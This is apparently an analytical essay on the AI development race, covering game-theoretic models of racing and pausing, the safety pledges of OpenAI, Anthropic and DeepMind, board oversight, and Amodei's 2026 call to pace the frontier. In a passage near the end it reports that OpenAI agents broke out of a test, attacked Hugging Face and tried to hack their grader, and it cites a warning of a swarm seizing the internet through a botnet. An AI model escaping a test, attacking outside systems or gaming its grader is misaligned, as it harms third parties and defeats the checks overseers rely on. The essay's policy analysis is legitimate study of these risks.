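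AI companies also have reasons to withhold information from one another. A company that proved how good its unreleased models were might have to show rivals how it built them, and one that had fallen behind would not want its investors to know. Leaders could therefore remain optimistic about their own companies even if they reasoned perfectly. If wishful thinking also leads them to overestimate their companies, sharing information would do less to correct their optimism.

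Scholars still disagree about whether mutual optimism can cause a war between rational states. Fey and Ramsay argued in 2007 that it can't, and that many models produce wars only because they give the two sides no way to avoid fighting. Slantchev and Tarar defend the older view that it can. Real people need not be so rational. In a wargame experiment that Dominic Johnson and colleagues published in 2006, participants tended to overestimate how well they would do, and those who were more overconfident were more likely to attack. This fits the view that mutual optimism can cause war, although players in a simulated war risk far less than governments do.

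### What kind of game the race is

People who disagree about whether AI companies could slow down together often disagree about what kind of game the companies are playing. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer a joint slowdown to a race. In an assurance game, each side would slow down if it were confident that the other would too. Some companies may instead prefer racing to a joint slowdown, in which case better communication and trust won't be enough.

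The two-company example can produce all three, depending on what the leaders believe. The table shows one leader's estimate of the chance of avoiding catastrophe, and assumes that her rival holds the same beliefs in reverse. If she races while her rival slows down, she has an 80% chance of winning.

| What she believes | Both race | Only she slows | Only she races | Both slow | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
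| Each company carries a 20% risk | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 | She gains nothing by racing |
| Hers carries 12% and her rival's 28%, and a joint slowdown cuts each by ten points | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.90 | Assurance game |
| Hers carries 5% and her rival's 35% | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.84 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Hers carries 5%, her rival's 35%, and she has a 70% chance of winning a race | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.84 | She prefers a race |

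The more dangerous each leader thinks the other is, the harder it is for them to cooperate. In the assurance game, each leader only needs to know that the other will keep her word. In the prisoner's dilemma, each would break her word even if she trusted the other completely, so an agreement needs penalties or some other way to enforce it. In the last case, a leader won't sign an agreement unless the terms change or she becomes less confident.

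Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum regard the prisoner's dilemma as central to the case for racing. They give racing lower scores, which turns the dilemma into an assurance game.

Holden Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours in July 2025 that racing to build AI would be wrong, in the way that littering is wrong, if everyone wanted to go slowly and raced only to beat the others. But he thinks too many of the people building AI don't want to slow down. Some don't believe in the danger, and he suspects others would accept a 10% chance of destroying the world for a 10% chance of building the most successful business in history. He compared competing with such people to fighting off tigers in the wilderness, which he wouldn't call defecting in a prisoner's dilemma.

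He also considered a subtler moral argument, that a person should ask what would happen if everyone who reasoned the same way made the same choice. He thought this made little difference in the case of AI, because the others in the race have different reasons for racing, so whether he leaves has almost no connection with whether they do.

Wiblin suggested that the heads of other companies might be more frightened than they admit, and so might welcome a slowdown that preserved their relative positions. Karnofsky replied that he knew a fair amount about what the main figures say in different settings, and that almost nothing would change if they all revealed their true opinions. He said he would be very surprised if Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg or the people developing AI in China secretly wanted to slow down.

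Events since then have counted somewhat against this prediction. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Musk all voiced support for pacing soon after Dario Amodei called for it in September 2026. But public support commits them to little, and Zuckerberg and the Chinese developers are not among those named, so Karnofsky's prediction may still hold for some developers.

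In her April post *An easy coordination problem?*, Katja Grace (2026) questions the common view that coordination is almost impossible. She points out that Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei have all warned of a huge and imminent danger, and asks what would go wrong if the four talked and decided to pause together. She thinks people with their wealth, ability and connections should be able to win over others and work out how to check compliance. One of them has been a world team champion at Diplomacy, a board game about negotiation. She also asks whether none of them can reach China's leader, and whether they have nothing he wants.

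The four might still be unable to coordinate. Hassabis works for Google, and Altman and Amodei need investors who expect their companies to grow. Musk and Altman were about to face each other in court. Even if all four agreed, Meta and the Chinese developers could carry on. But Grace is right to ask for particulars. A leader who says coordination is impossible should be able to explain whom he approached, what he offered and why they refused.

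Karnofsky and Grace are partly talking about different people. Grace's question matters most for leaders who say they want a slowdown, and Karnofsky's objection for those who don't. If the willing companies are well ahead, they could slow down for a while without being overtaken by rivals who prefer to race. If those rivals are only a few weeks behind, a private agreement among the willing companies would soon need government help.

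A similar dispute exists about states. The forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2026) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in 2024 that an international treaty on safety "seems fanciful to me". The post disputes that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, an assumption often behind that kind of pessimism.

### More companies, and slower ones

A two-company example can't show what happens when more companies join. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed, which improves their chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe. In the model, if the same total resources are spread over more companies, each puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

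When the number of firms passes a critical level, reaching AGI is on average worse for them than not reaching it, yet they keep racing. In a summary from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". Tan reached a similar result with a model of two rushing competitors and calls these conditions the "suicide region". Neither explanation requires a firm to believe it is safer than the others.

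This is a problem for a founder who starts another company because she doesn't trust the existing ones. In the model, however, a newcomer such as a government project that puts safety before speed can help by leading private firms to be more careful. A careful private company might have some of the same effect if its rivals were convinced it would stay careful.

The effect of giving firms more money and computing power also depends on how many firms are competing. Extra resources always make AGI arrive sooner, but when there are few firms, those resources can also make it safer, because the firms spend more on safety as well as on speed. When there are too many firms, extra resources increase the danger. Limiting access to computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in an industry with only two or three serious competitors.

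Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about credible commitments. If one firm can convince its rivals that it will move more slowly and invest more in safety, they should slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. In the earlier example, the leader who trusted only her own company refused to slow down alone because her chance of winning would fall to 20%. If her rival also slowed down somewhat in response, so that her chance fell only to 40%, slowing down would score

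0.4 × 0.99 + 0.6 × 0.69 = 0.81

and she would do it, even though she still thought her rival seven times as dangerous. Her decision therefore depends on how she expects her rival to respond as well as on how dangerous she thinks it is. Karnofsky expects most of Anthropic's rivals to be delighted if it slows down, while the model predicts that they would relax a little.

The weakness of this result is that it requires a credible commitment to slow down. Companies can easily announce a slowdown, but rivals have to believe it, and a firm that has promised to be slow has a reason to cheat once its rivals relax. The explanation also depends on the number of firms and their resources, and leaves out what each firm thinks of the others. The model predicts that a leader will slow down when a rival commits to caution, but a leader convinced that the rival's AI would be a disaster might not.

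### Companies that care only about profit

Fudenberg and Koh show that even two firms that care only about profit might hold back, because a disaster would end their profits too. In their model, each firm can change its speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety knowledge advances at a steady pace, slower than full-speed development. Once the more capable firm's AI gets ahead of this knowledge, both firms face a risk of disaster, which generally grows with the gap. The risk continues during a pause until safety knowledge catches up.

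The outcome depends on how large the risk is:

- **Low risk:** Racing is a stable outcome, and the firms can't keep up a permanent joint pause.
- **Intermediate risk:** Both racing and pacing are stable, so the same two firms could do either, depending on what each expects of the other.
- **High risk:** Pacing is stable and racing at full speed isn't.

When the firms pace themselves, the one that is behind develops AI at full speed until it catches up. The leader may go somewhat beyond what is known to be safe, but then waits. Once the firms are level and not too far ahead of safety, both pause until safety catches up and then advance alongside it. Patient firms can sustain this more easily because they care more about the profits a disaster would destroy. Faster progress on safety also helps, but the firms could still get stuck in a race even if safety advanced almost as quickly as they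 could develop AI.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. If a firm can hide a new capability for some time before releasing it, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes cheating more attractive. Fudenberg and Koh therefore want companies to be more open about the models they use internally. Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes a race more dangerous, but in their older model each team chooses its precautions only once, so learning that a rival is close gives it a reason to cut them. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep watching and responding, so openness helps each of them deter the other from breaking away. Tan warns that verifying companies' research can slow a race during development but make it less stable in its final stage, when one competitor may be about to break out.

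Fudenberg and Koh's model includes only the harm a disaster would do to the firms themselves. They note that firms would find it easier to hold back if they also cared about the harm to everyone else. The model may therefore understate AI companies' willingness to hold back, since their leaders presumably don't want people to die.

In another respect, the model is too favorable to AI leaders. Its measure of danger depends on how far the most capable AI has outpaced safety, regardless of which firm built it. But a leader who thinks AI is safe in her hands and dangerous in her rival's would care very much which firm built it. Pacing requires her to wait while her rival catches up, which she has told her staff and investors must not happen. Two greedy firms might therefore find it easier to slow down than two firms that each sincerely believe they are protecting the world from the other.

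### A moratorium between two states

Governments could impose a slowdown that companies would not accept on their own, but they may have the same fears about one another. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Each state values its own safe victory at 1 and its rival's safe victory at 1 minus the "winner's advantage", which ranges from 0 to 1 and works much like enmity. Unlike Armstrong and colleagues' model, this one allows a catastrophe to be much worse than losing to a hated rival.

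If both states think a catastrophe would be bad enough, each prefers to pause whatever the other does. If both fear losing more than they fear catastrophe, they race. This is most likely when they are almost level, because cutting corners can then decide who wins. Between these extremes, the states may be in an assurance game, in which each would pause if it trusted the other to do so.

The remaining situation resembles the one that AI leaders often describe. The state in front pauses because it fears a catastrophe and thinks it will probably win anyway, while the state behind races because it sees a chance to overtake. Pausing is still the leading state's best choice, given how it values the outcomes. A large lead can therefore make a careful state more willing to pause, even when it knows that its rival won't.

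A smaller advantage for the winner makes a joint pause easier to sustain. Moderate uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible also helps, because neither state can be sure that a sprint would succeed. Leaders who tell governments, perhaps correctly, that superintelligence is near and that whoever builds it first will dominate the world are therefore strengthening two of the reasons to race.

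Roussel and colleagues argue that states are becoming more likely to accept a moratorium because people increasingly see superintelligence as dangerous. They cite opinion polls and warnings by researchers, but these are weak evidence of what the American and Chinese governments believe, which is what matters in the model. Two of the seven authors hold positions at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a moratorium, so their argument warrants the same scrutiny as company leaders' arguments for racing.

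The model also assumes that racing is equally dangerous whichever state does it, so it excludes the claim that America, for example, would build superintelligence more carefully than China. It treats each state as a single decision-maker and leaves out the profits of the companies inside it. A government might want to pause while its largest AI companies lobbied against a pause.

### What people do when they fall behind

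All these models assume how people would behave. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, observed pairs of people playing a simple version of the race, in which each player chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved her one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. Every unsafe choice also raised the probability that she would suffer a setback if she won or tied. For a player who always made the unsafe choice, that probability reached 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of being the last.

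Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted that people facing a higher maximum risk would be more careful. They found no difference between the groups with maximum risks of 60% and 90%. A separate measure of people's willingness to take risks also did not predict how they played.

They then looked for other patterns among 338 participants. The clearest was that players tended to copy their opponents' unsafe choices. The odds that a player would choose unsafe development were nearly twice as high if her opponent had just done so. Players who had fallen behind also tended to choose it more often than those who were ahead. This result is less certain, because the effect of a player's position depended on her choice in the previous round. When both players had just chosen safely, being ahead made the next choice significantly safer in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) but not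 in another (p = 0.113). The researchers hadn't predicted either pattern, so other experiments need to test both before anyone relies on them.

A reckless player in the game endangered only her own winnings, but a reckless AI company may endanger everyone. Fear of a shared catastrophe might make people more careful, or it might make them race harder to keep a dangerous rival from winning. Adding a shared risk to the game would help separate these effects, especially if the experimenters told some players that their opponent was more dangerous than they were.

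Even so, the players had no reason to think an opponent's victory would harm the world. Competition and a modest payoff were enough to make many of them choose speed. If AI leaders respond to a rival's progress in the same way, some may cut corners mainly because they hate falling behind, and later sincerely say they did it because it would be dangerous for the other company to win.

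## Promises to stop or give way, and who decides when they apply

A leader who expects competition to cloud her judgement can decide in advance when her company will stop. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all published such commitments, but each company usually judges for itself when its commitments apply.

### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said it was concerned that the late stages of AGI development could become a race that left no time for safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It said it would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

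The Charter names no judge, so OpenAI decides whether a rival qualifies. Suppose its leaders think that an Anthropic victory would carry a 35% risk of catastrophe and their own only 5%. They will sincerely conclude that Anthropic isn't safety-conscious and that the clause doesn't apply. If wishful thinking produced the gap between those two figures, it has kept the promise from taking effect, even though no one has broken it. Overconfidence about winning has the same effect, because the clause covers only a project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does.

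A leader whose rivals really were reckless would also decline to help them, and she would be right. We can therefore infer very little about OpenAI's reasons from the fact that it hasn't invoked the clause.

The timing condition is easier to check, and it may already be met. Altman recently said he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and advocates who monitor OpenAI's restructuring. If he is right, any developer close behind OpenAI probably has a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The remaining questions are whether that developer is ahead and whether it is careful enough. The campaign asks OpenAI to confirm that it is still committed to the promise and to describe what it has done to prepare, but doesn't argue that the clause now applies.

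The clause still stands, although OpenAI rarely mentions it. When Altman published five new principles in April 2026, he left it out, and Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside. He wrote instead that OpenAI expected periods when it would need to collaborate with "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. He didn't specify what would trigger this collaboration, and a company could collaborate in this way without ceasing to compete. In June, OpenAI (2026) said the five principles guide its work.

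But OpenAI can't simply replace the Charter. When it restructured in October 2025, it agreed in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) to publish the Charter as a description of the principles it would use to carry out its mission. Delaware News (2025) reports that Delaware's attorney general went slightly further and made using those principles a condition. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in September 2026, with the clause intact.

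The promise has less legal weight than it used to. Under the operating agreement that governed OpenAI's business before 2025, the Charter's principles took precedence over any obligation to make a profit, as Not For Private Gain pointed out in an earlier letter. Now OpenAI could probably satisfy both attorneys general by publishing the Charter, even if it never found a rival that qualified.

OpenAI has also used the clause to win trust. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) cites the clause as one of several features of the company's structure meant to align its incentives with a good outcome. Another was a cap on investors' returns, which the restructuring removed.

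Altman still discusses something like the clause in private. In October 2026 he told staff about three ways the industry might handle superintelligence, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*: an international regulator, a merger of the main laboratories, or a single company so far ahead that it could stop everyone else. Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026), a Chinese account of that report, adds that he preferred the regulator and opposed the single company. But he also said that OpenAI couldn't give up its competitive position while it waited for others to agree, although in 2018 it had promised to give up that position if a suitable rival emerged.

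### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) restates the original promise "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, adapted from the levels laboratories use for handling dangerous germs. If a model might have reached a new level, Anthropic had to have that level's safeguards ready, and it promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind.

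From 2024, Anthropic's chief executive and its "Responsible Scaling Officer" decided whether a model had crossed a threshold in the company's scaling policy. The first two people to hold that post, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan, are both founders of the company. The board approved changes to the policy after consulting Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
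|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 19, 2023 | Promised to pause if safeguards fell behind capabilities |
| 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | Tied safeguards to particular dangerous capabilities and allowed longer gaps between routine tests |
| 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | Added a weapons threshold and split the threshold for automated AI research in two |
| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | Narrowed the kinds of insider that security had to stop from stealing a model |
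| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | Replaced the general pledge to pause with published goals, regular risk reports and narrower promises |
| 3.1 to 3.4 | Spring to July 8, 2026 | Stated Anthropic's freedom to pause more clearly, and revised two capability thresholds and the rules for risk reports |

The original policy did change what Anthropic did. In May 2025 the company couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons, so it applied stricter safeguards when it released the model. Anthropic met the policy's security standard, but it had made the standard easier to meet by narrowing it eight days before the release.

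Anthropic said the 2024 rewrite came from a year's experience and from studying how other high-risk industries manage danger. When it made a much larger change in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) said it was reinforcing what had worked and making its decisions more transparent. It argued that tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model was dangerous, that governments had become less willing to regulate, and that no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. Kaplan told *Time* magazine that Anthropic wouldn't help anyone by stopping training while its competitors raced ahead.

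Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company thinks the whole industry should do from what it promises to do on its own. An appendix on competitors retains a promise to delay dangerous development while Anthropic has a significant lead. The promise therefore binds the company when delay would hurt it least, and hardly binds it in a close race, when cutting corners is most tempting. Anthropic itself judges how large its lead is.

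Critics reply that a pledge to stop is worth making only because stopping would hurt the company. Anthropic had rivals in 2023 too and knew they might not follow. Chris Painter of METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, had seen a draft of the new policy and told *Time* he feared that without fixed thresholds the danger could rise gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm.

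Anthropic's defenders can point out that the new commitments are easier to check. In February 2026 the company set a goal of becoming, by January 2027, as good at finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met the goal in October, after comparing its automated system with five months of outside attempts. Anthropic wrote the goal and judged the result itself, but readers can at least compare the two, which a vague pledge to be careful wouldn't have allowed. However, the goal served the company's commercial interest in safe products, so meeting it doesn't show how Anthropic would treat a promise to give up its lead.

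Version 3.4 remains in force. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists revised thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons among that year's changes. In November the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of the policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). The Future of Life Institute and its chair, Max Tegmark, condemned the company for racing to build self-improving AI.

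On November 30, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It also put off training its next model. Anthropic had stated in version 3.1 of its policy that it could pause whenever it thought this appropriate, even if the policy didn't require it. The company therefore chose to pause nine months after giving up a broad duty to stop. People who worry that Anthropic abandoned its pledge out of greed have to explain that choice, though Anthropic can also reverse it on its own.

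### What a company may do if a rival goes first

A promise to be careful can include an exception for when rivals are careless. In the 2023 version of its policy, Anthropic limited this exception to an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. It said it would loosen its restrictions only in consultation with governments.

The 2024 version extended the exception from rogue states to Anthropic's ordinary competitors. If another developer had passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic could lower its own. It would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to act.

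OpenAI adopted a similar exception in April 2025, in the second version of its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide whether a model is safe enough to release or keep developing. If a rival releases a model with a high or critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its requirements for that capability. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

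A careful company can sensibly argue that it protects few people by refusing to give dangerous help that anyone can already get from a careless company's model. But the argument depends on how much harm each extra model adds, and OpenAI measures that itself. If several companies reason this way, each can lower its safeguards to just above the weakest competitor's and still call itself more careful. The requirement to announce the change at least lets outsiders see it. Anthropic's 2024 exception, by contrast, allowed the company to act because a rival was about to do something dangerous, which is harder to confirm.

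In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind wrote that its use of the measures in the framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, since safeguards protect society much less if only one company has them. Stating this condition in advance is more candid than promising to act alone and later withdrawing the promise. The condition also gives DeepMind the widest exception, because DeepMind can use it even if no rival has released anything dangerous. Internal councils decide how to respond when a model nears a dangerous capability.

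OpenAI hadn't yet written safeguards for models with critical capabilities, so it promised to update its framework before any model reached that level, and to stop further development of any model that did. Not For Private Gain reports that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused some training and testing as its Astra model approached critical skill at cyberattacks, then classified Astra as critical without having updated the framework. On August 18 it promised new safeguards and an update, and on August 28 it restarted its largest training run. The pause shows that the framework had some effect, but OpenAI was writing the standard for resuming when it already had a finished model waiting for release.

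In May 2026 OpenAI also published a narrower document to comply with a Californian law and the European Union's code of practice. OpenAI can face penalties under the Californian law for breaking the commitments in that document, but they don't include the promise to stop at critical capabilities.

### Boards that could overrule a leader

A promise is harder for a chief executive to reinterpret if someone else can enforce it. OpenAI's board had that power in November 2023. It was a non-profit's board with no duty to investors, and it could dismiss Altman. On November 17, four of its six members did so, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

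Altman was back within five days. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever signed it too, although he had voted to remove Altman. OpenAI had been preparing a sale of staff shares that valued it at about $86 billion, so many of the employees who signed stood to lose a lot of money if it collapsed. They may also have thought, reasonably, that the board had acted badly and explained itself poorly.

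People still disagree about whether the firing concerned safety. eWeek's *Sam Altman Wrote OpenAI's Principles. The Timing Is Hard to Ignore*, citing the New Yorker, reports that Sutskever had compiled about 70 pages of messages in which he alleged Altman misled the board about safety procedures. A law firm hired by OpenAI concluded that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not concern about safety or the pace of development. The episode is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI's leaders resisted a slowdown, but much stronger evidence that a board with full legal power over a chief executive can be unable to use it when the staff and the main investor side with him.

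Sutskever later testified that the board also discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic during the leadership crisis. This was the closest thing to giving way to a rival that OpenAI's board is known to have considered. But the board was trying to end the crisis, and the talks quickly failed.

Two and a half years later, Olson (2026), in *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*, saw little chance of another such dismissal because the board's new members were pressing the company to deliver returns. Under the 2025 agreement with California, the non-profit still appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security questions, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the non-profit can halt a model's release even when OpenAI's own thresholds would permit it.

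Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen called the non-profit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, has since provided some evidence. He testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally asked for delays to models twice, and had caused other delays by requesting more information. He reported no pushback. The length and cost of the delays aren't public, and a delay of a few days would be a poor test of the committee's independence.

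Kolter's committee consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that it had its own staff. The agreement expressly lets the committee halt releases, but the models that attacked Hugging Face in July were still in testing. The committee also oversees development, though OpenAI hasn't explained how far the committee's right of approval extends there. According to the critics' *OpenAI Report Card*, nine of the non-profit's eleven board members also sit on the company's board. One of the other two is Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher who joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for appointing a second independent member.

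At Anthropic, the outside check on the leaders is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the directors. On most other matters, the seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes through a single share owned by their company, according to the October 2026 share filing. They lose this control if the number of founders in that company stays below three for 90 days. The trust has no end date, but its terms can change.

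This arrangement would protect Anthropic from investors who wanted it to hurry, but it does little to protect the public from a mistaken belief that the founders share. If all seven are too sure that Anthropic should be at the front, outside shareholders can't correct them, and the trustees would have to do it through the directors they elect. Those directors could in principle replace the chief executive, but they would then face the same problem as OpenAI's board, because staff might leave with the founders.

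Google DeepMind has no comparable body because Google owns it. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, quotes similar missions from all three companies, but the missions differ in legal weight. Anthropic's promise to benefit humanity is in its certificate of incorporation, OpenAI's is in its Charter, and DeepMind's is on the "About" page of its website.

### Changed circumstances or changed interests

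The people who revised these promises may have learned that the old ones were unworkable, and they may also have found reasons to drop promises that had become expensive to keep. Much of the record is consistent with both explanations, because a promise to stop becomes expensive at about the same time as the people who made it learn what stopping would involve.

A single revision therefore can't settle much. Suppose that honest leaders would loosen a promise like Anthropic's 60% of the time, and self-interested ones 90% of the time. An observer who began with even odds should, after seeing one loosening, put the chance of self-interest at 60%. Other evidence would separate the two readings better:

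| Evidence | If circumstances changed | If interests shaped the revision |
|---|---|---|
| The reason given | It was hard to foresee when the company made the promise | It was already true then |
| The size of the change | It goes only as far as the reason requires | It removes other costly duties too |
| Later good news | The company restores the promise when the obstacle goes | It finds a new reason not to |
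| Disinterested reviewers | Most would have approved the change in advance | Most would have objected |

The record on the first of these is mixed. Anthropic couldn't easily have foreseen in 2023 how far governments would turn against regulation, but the possibility that rivals wouldn't stop was part of the problem from the start. In July 2025, seven months before Anthropic rewrote its policy, Holden Karnofsky argued that companies shouldn't treat every early promise as binding. So he didn't invent the argument to excuse the rewrite, though he worked for Anthropic when he made it.

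Some broken promises don't depend on rivals' conduct. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on aligning superintelligence. It dissolved the team the following year, and eWeek repeats the New Yorker's report that the team had received far less than promised. No competitor prevented OpenAI from supplying the computing power, and the company presumably had more profitable uses for it. This favours self-interest as the explanation, although managers can also sincerely decide that a research plan isn't working.

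The most useful test of these promises may be under way. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it couldn't sensibly stop while its competitors raced ahead. By the end of November, the leaders of several of those competitors publicly favoured limits. If they mean it, that obstacle will have shrunk, and Anthropic's original explanation implies that it should make a firm promise again, with a trigger that someone else can judge. The same test applies to OpenAI, which could name the rivals it would consider careful enough to assist, or let its non-profit's independent directors name them.

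## Leaders who ask the whole industry to slow down

A leader who asks every company to slow down gives up nothing until the others agree, so her request alone is weak evidence of what she believes. She may think her company is the safest and still prefer a fair joint slowdown to a race. She may think all the companies are equally dangerous. Or she may only want to slow her rivals down. Outsiders can learn more from the terms she proposes and from what she does while she waits for an answer.

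Researchers have been able to study both AI leaders' self-serving beliefs and their willingness to slow down since September 12, 2026, when Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* and Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis endorsed it.

### Amodei's plan and its limit

Two things had convinced Amodei that investing in safety was no longer enough. Since about the summer, AI had been advancing much faster because it was helping to build its own successors. He was also alarmed that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked companies including Hugging Face, where developers share AI models. Nobody had asked the agents to do this. By Amodei's account, some sacrificed themselves for the group while the swarm tried to hack the program that graded its performance.

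Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He wrote that it would be a mistake to treat the incident as one company's failure, though he could have used it to argue that OpenAI is careless and Anthropic isn't. He acknowledged that milder incidents had happened at Anthropic and asked every frontier company to act as if this one had happened to them.

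He proposed three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each company gives outside testers continuing, employee-like access, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments and report incidents.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
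- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

The evaluators are the only step Anthropic committed to on its own. They may embarrass the company, but they don't slow it down. The other steps would slow it down, but they depend on other people agreeing.

Amodei also saw a limit to how far democracies can slow down without China. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, quotes his warning that if American companies slow by more than their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party, those projects will pull ahead. Yet Amodei thought that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger. If the American lead is shorter than that, his plan can't provide the extra time unless China slows down too.

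In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that America can't simply stop, but asks what China would be leading in, since a country can be ahead in test scores and behind in robotics, factories or energy. He also objects that Amodei warns of AI escaping human control, but assumes that AI in China will obey the state that built it. This objection is only partly fair, because in a passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei says that Chinese projects would run "the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing", and would threaten democracies militarily even if they avoided those risks. But Amodei's comparison is odd, since the agents that prompted his essay belonged to an American company. He is applying the "better us than them" argument to countries, and he gives little evidence that American companies are more careful.

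America may also be able to slow down for longer than he thinks. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America's real advantage over China is having about nine times as much computing power for AI, rather than a few months' lead in research. As AI does more of the research, computing power increasingly determines how many researchers a country has and how fast they work, so a country with far more of it could slow down for a while and still recover its lead. Parrack considers how this could fail, for example if China pooled its computing power and America couldn't, or if export controls broke down.

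Amodei's own answer in November was to widen America's lead over China. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that he wants America to block shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China, stop Chinese developers from renting computing power abroad, and crack down on distillation, which means training a cheaper model on a stronger one's answers. These measures could allow more time for safety work. They would also protect Anthropic from some of its cheapest competitors, even if it didn't use the time for safety.

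### Who agreed and who didn't

Musk was the first of the three to respond, writing "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared, although he had stayed out of earlier calls for an industry slowdown. Altman agreed ninety minutes later. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reproduces his full message, in which he also promised to give independent evaluators the same access. Hassabis wrote in the evening that the direction was right but the details needed work.

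Altman had already been moving this way. Earlier that month he told Axios he suspected OpenAI would now be "paced by how quickly we can make progress on alignment and safety". He also wanted people to see OpenAI as "the most responsible company", the reputation Anthropic has always claimed.

Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang disagreed that the whole industry should slow down, according to *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown* (Huamani, 2026). Zuckerberg said each company had the responsibility and incentive to train its models safely by itself. Huang said market forces were already ensuring safety and no new laws were needed.

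The leaders who wanted oversight disagreed about who should provide it. Musk suggested that competitors test one another's new models for a week or two, because few government officials understand the technology well enough. Hassabis wanted a standards body like the one that polices American stockbrokers, which the industry would probably have to fund so that it could afford good staff and enough computing power. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, liked the idea of embedded evaluators but objected to "a handful of entities" controlling the process. All three made sensible arguments for arrangements that would give companies like their own a large say.

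### Whether the plan favours Anthropic

Critics of the companies suspected that the calls for restraint were a way to gain an advantage. Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic. The company was already winning the race when he asked everyone to slow down, and he wants governments to require the kind of testing and auditing that Anthropic already does, so its rivals would have more to change. Karpf expects Amodei to revise the proposals if they hinder the company. He also points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public.

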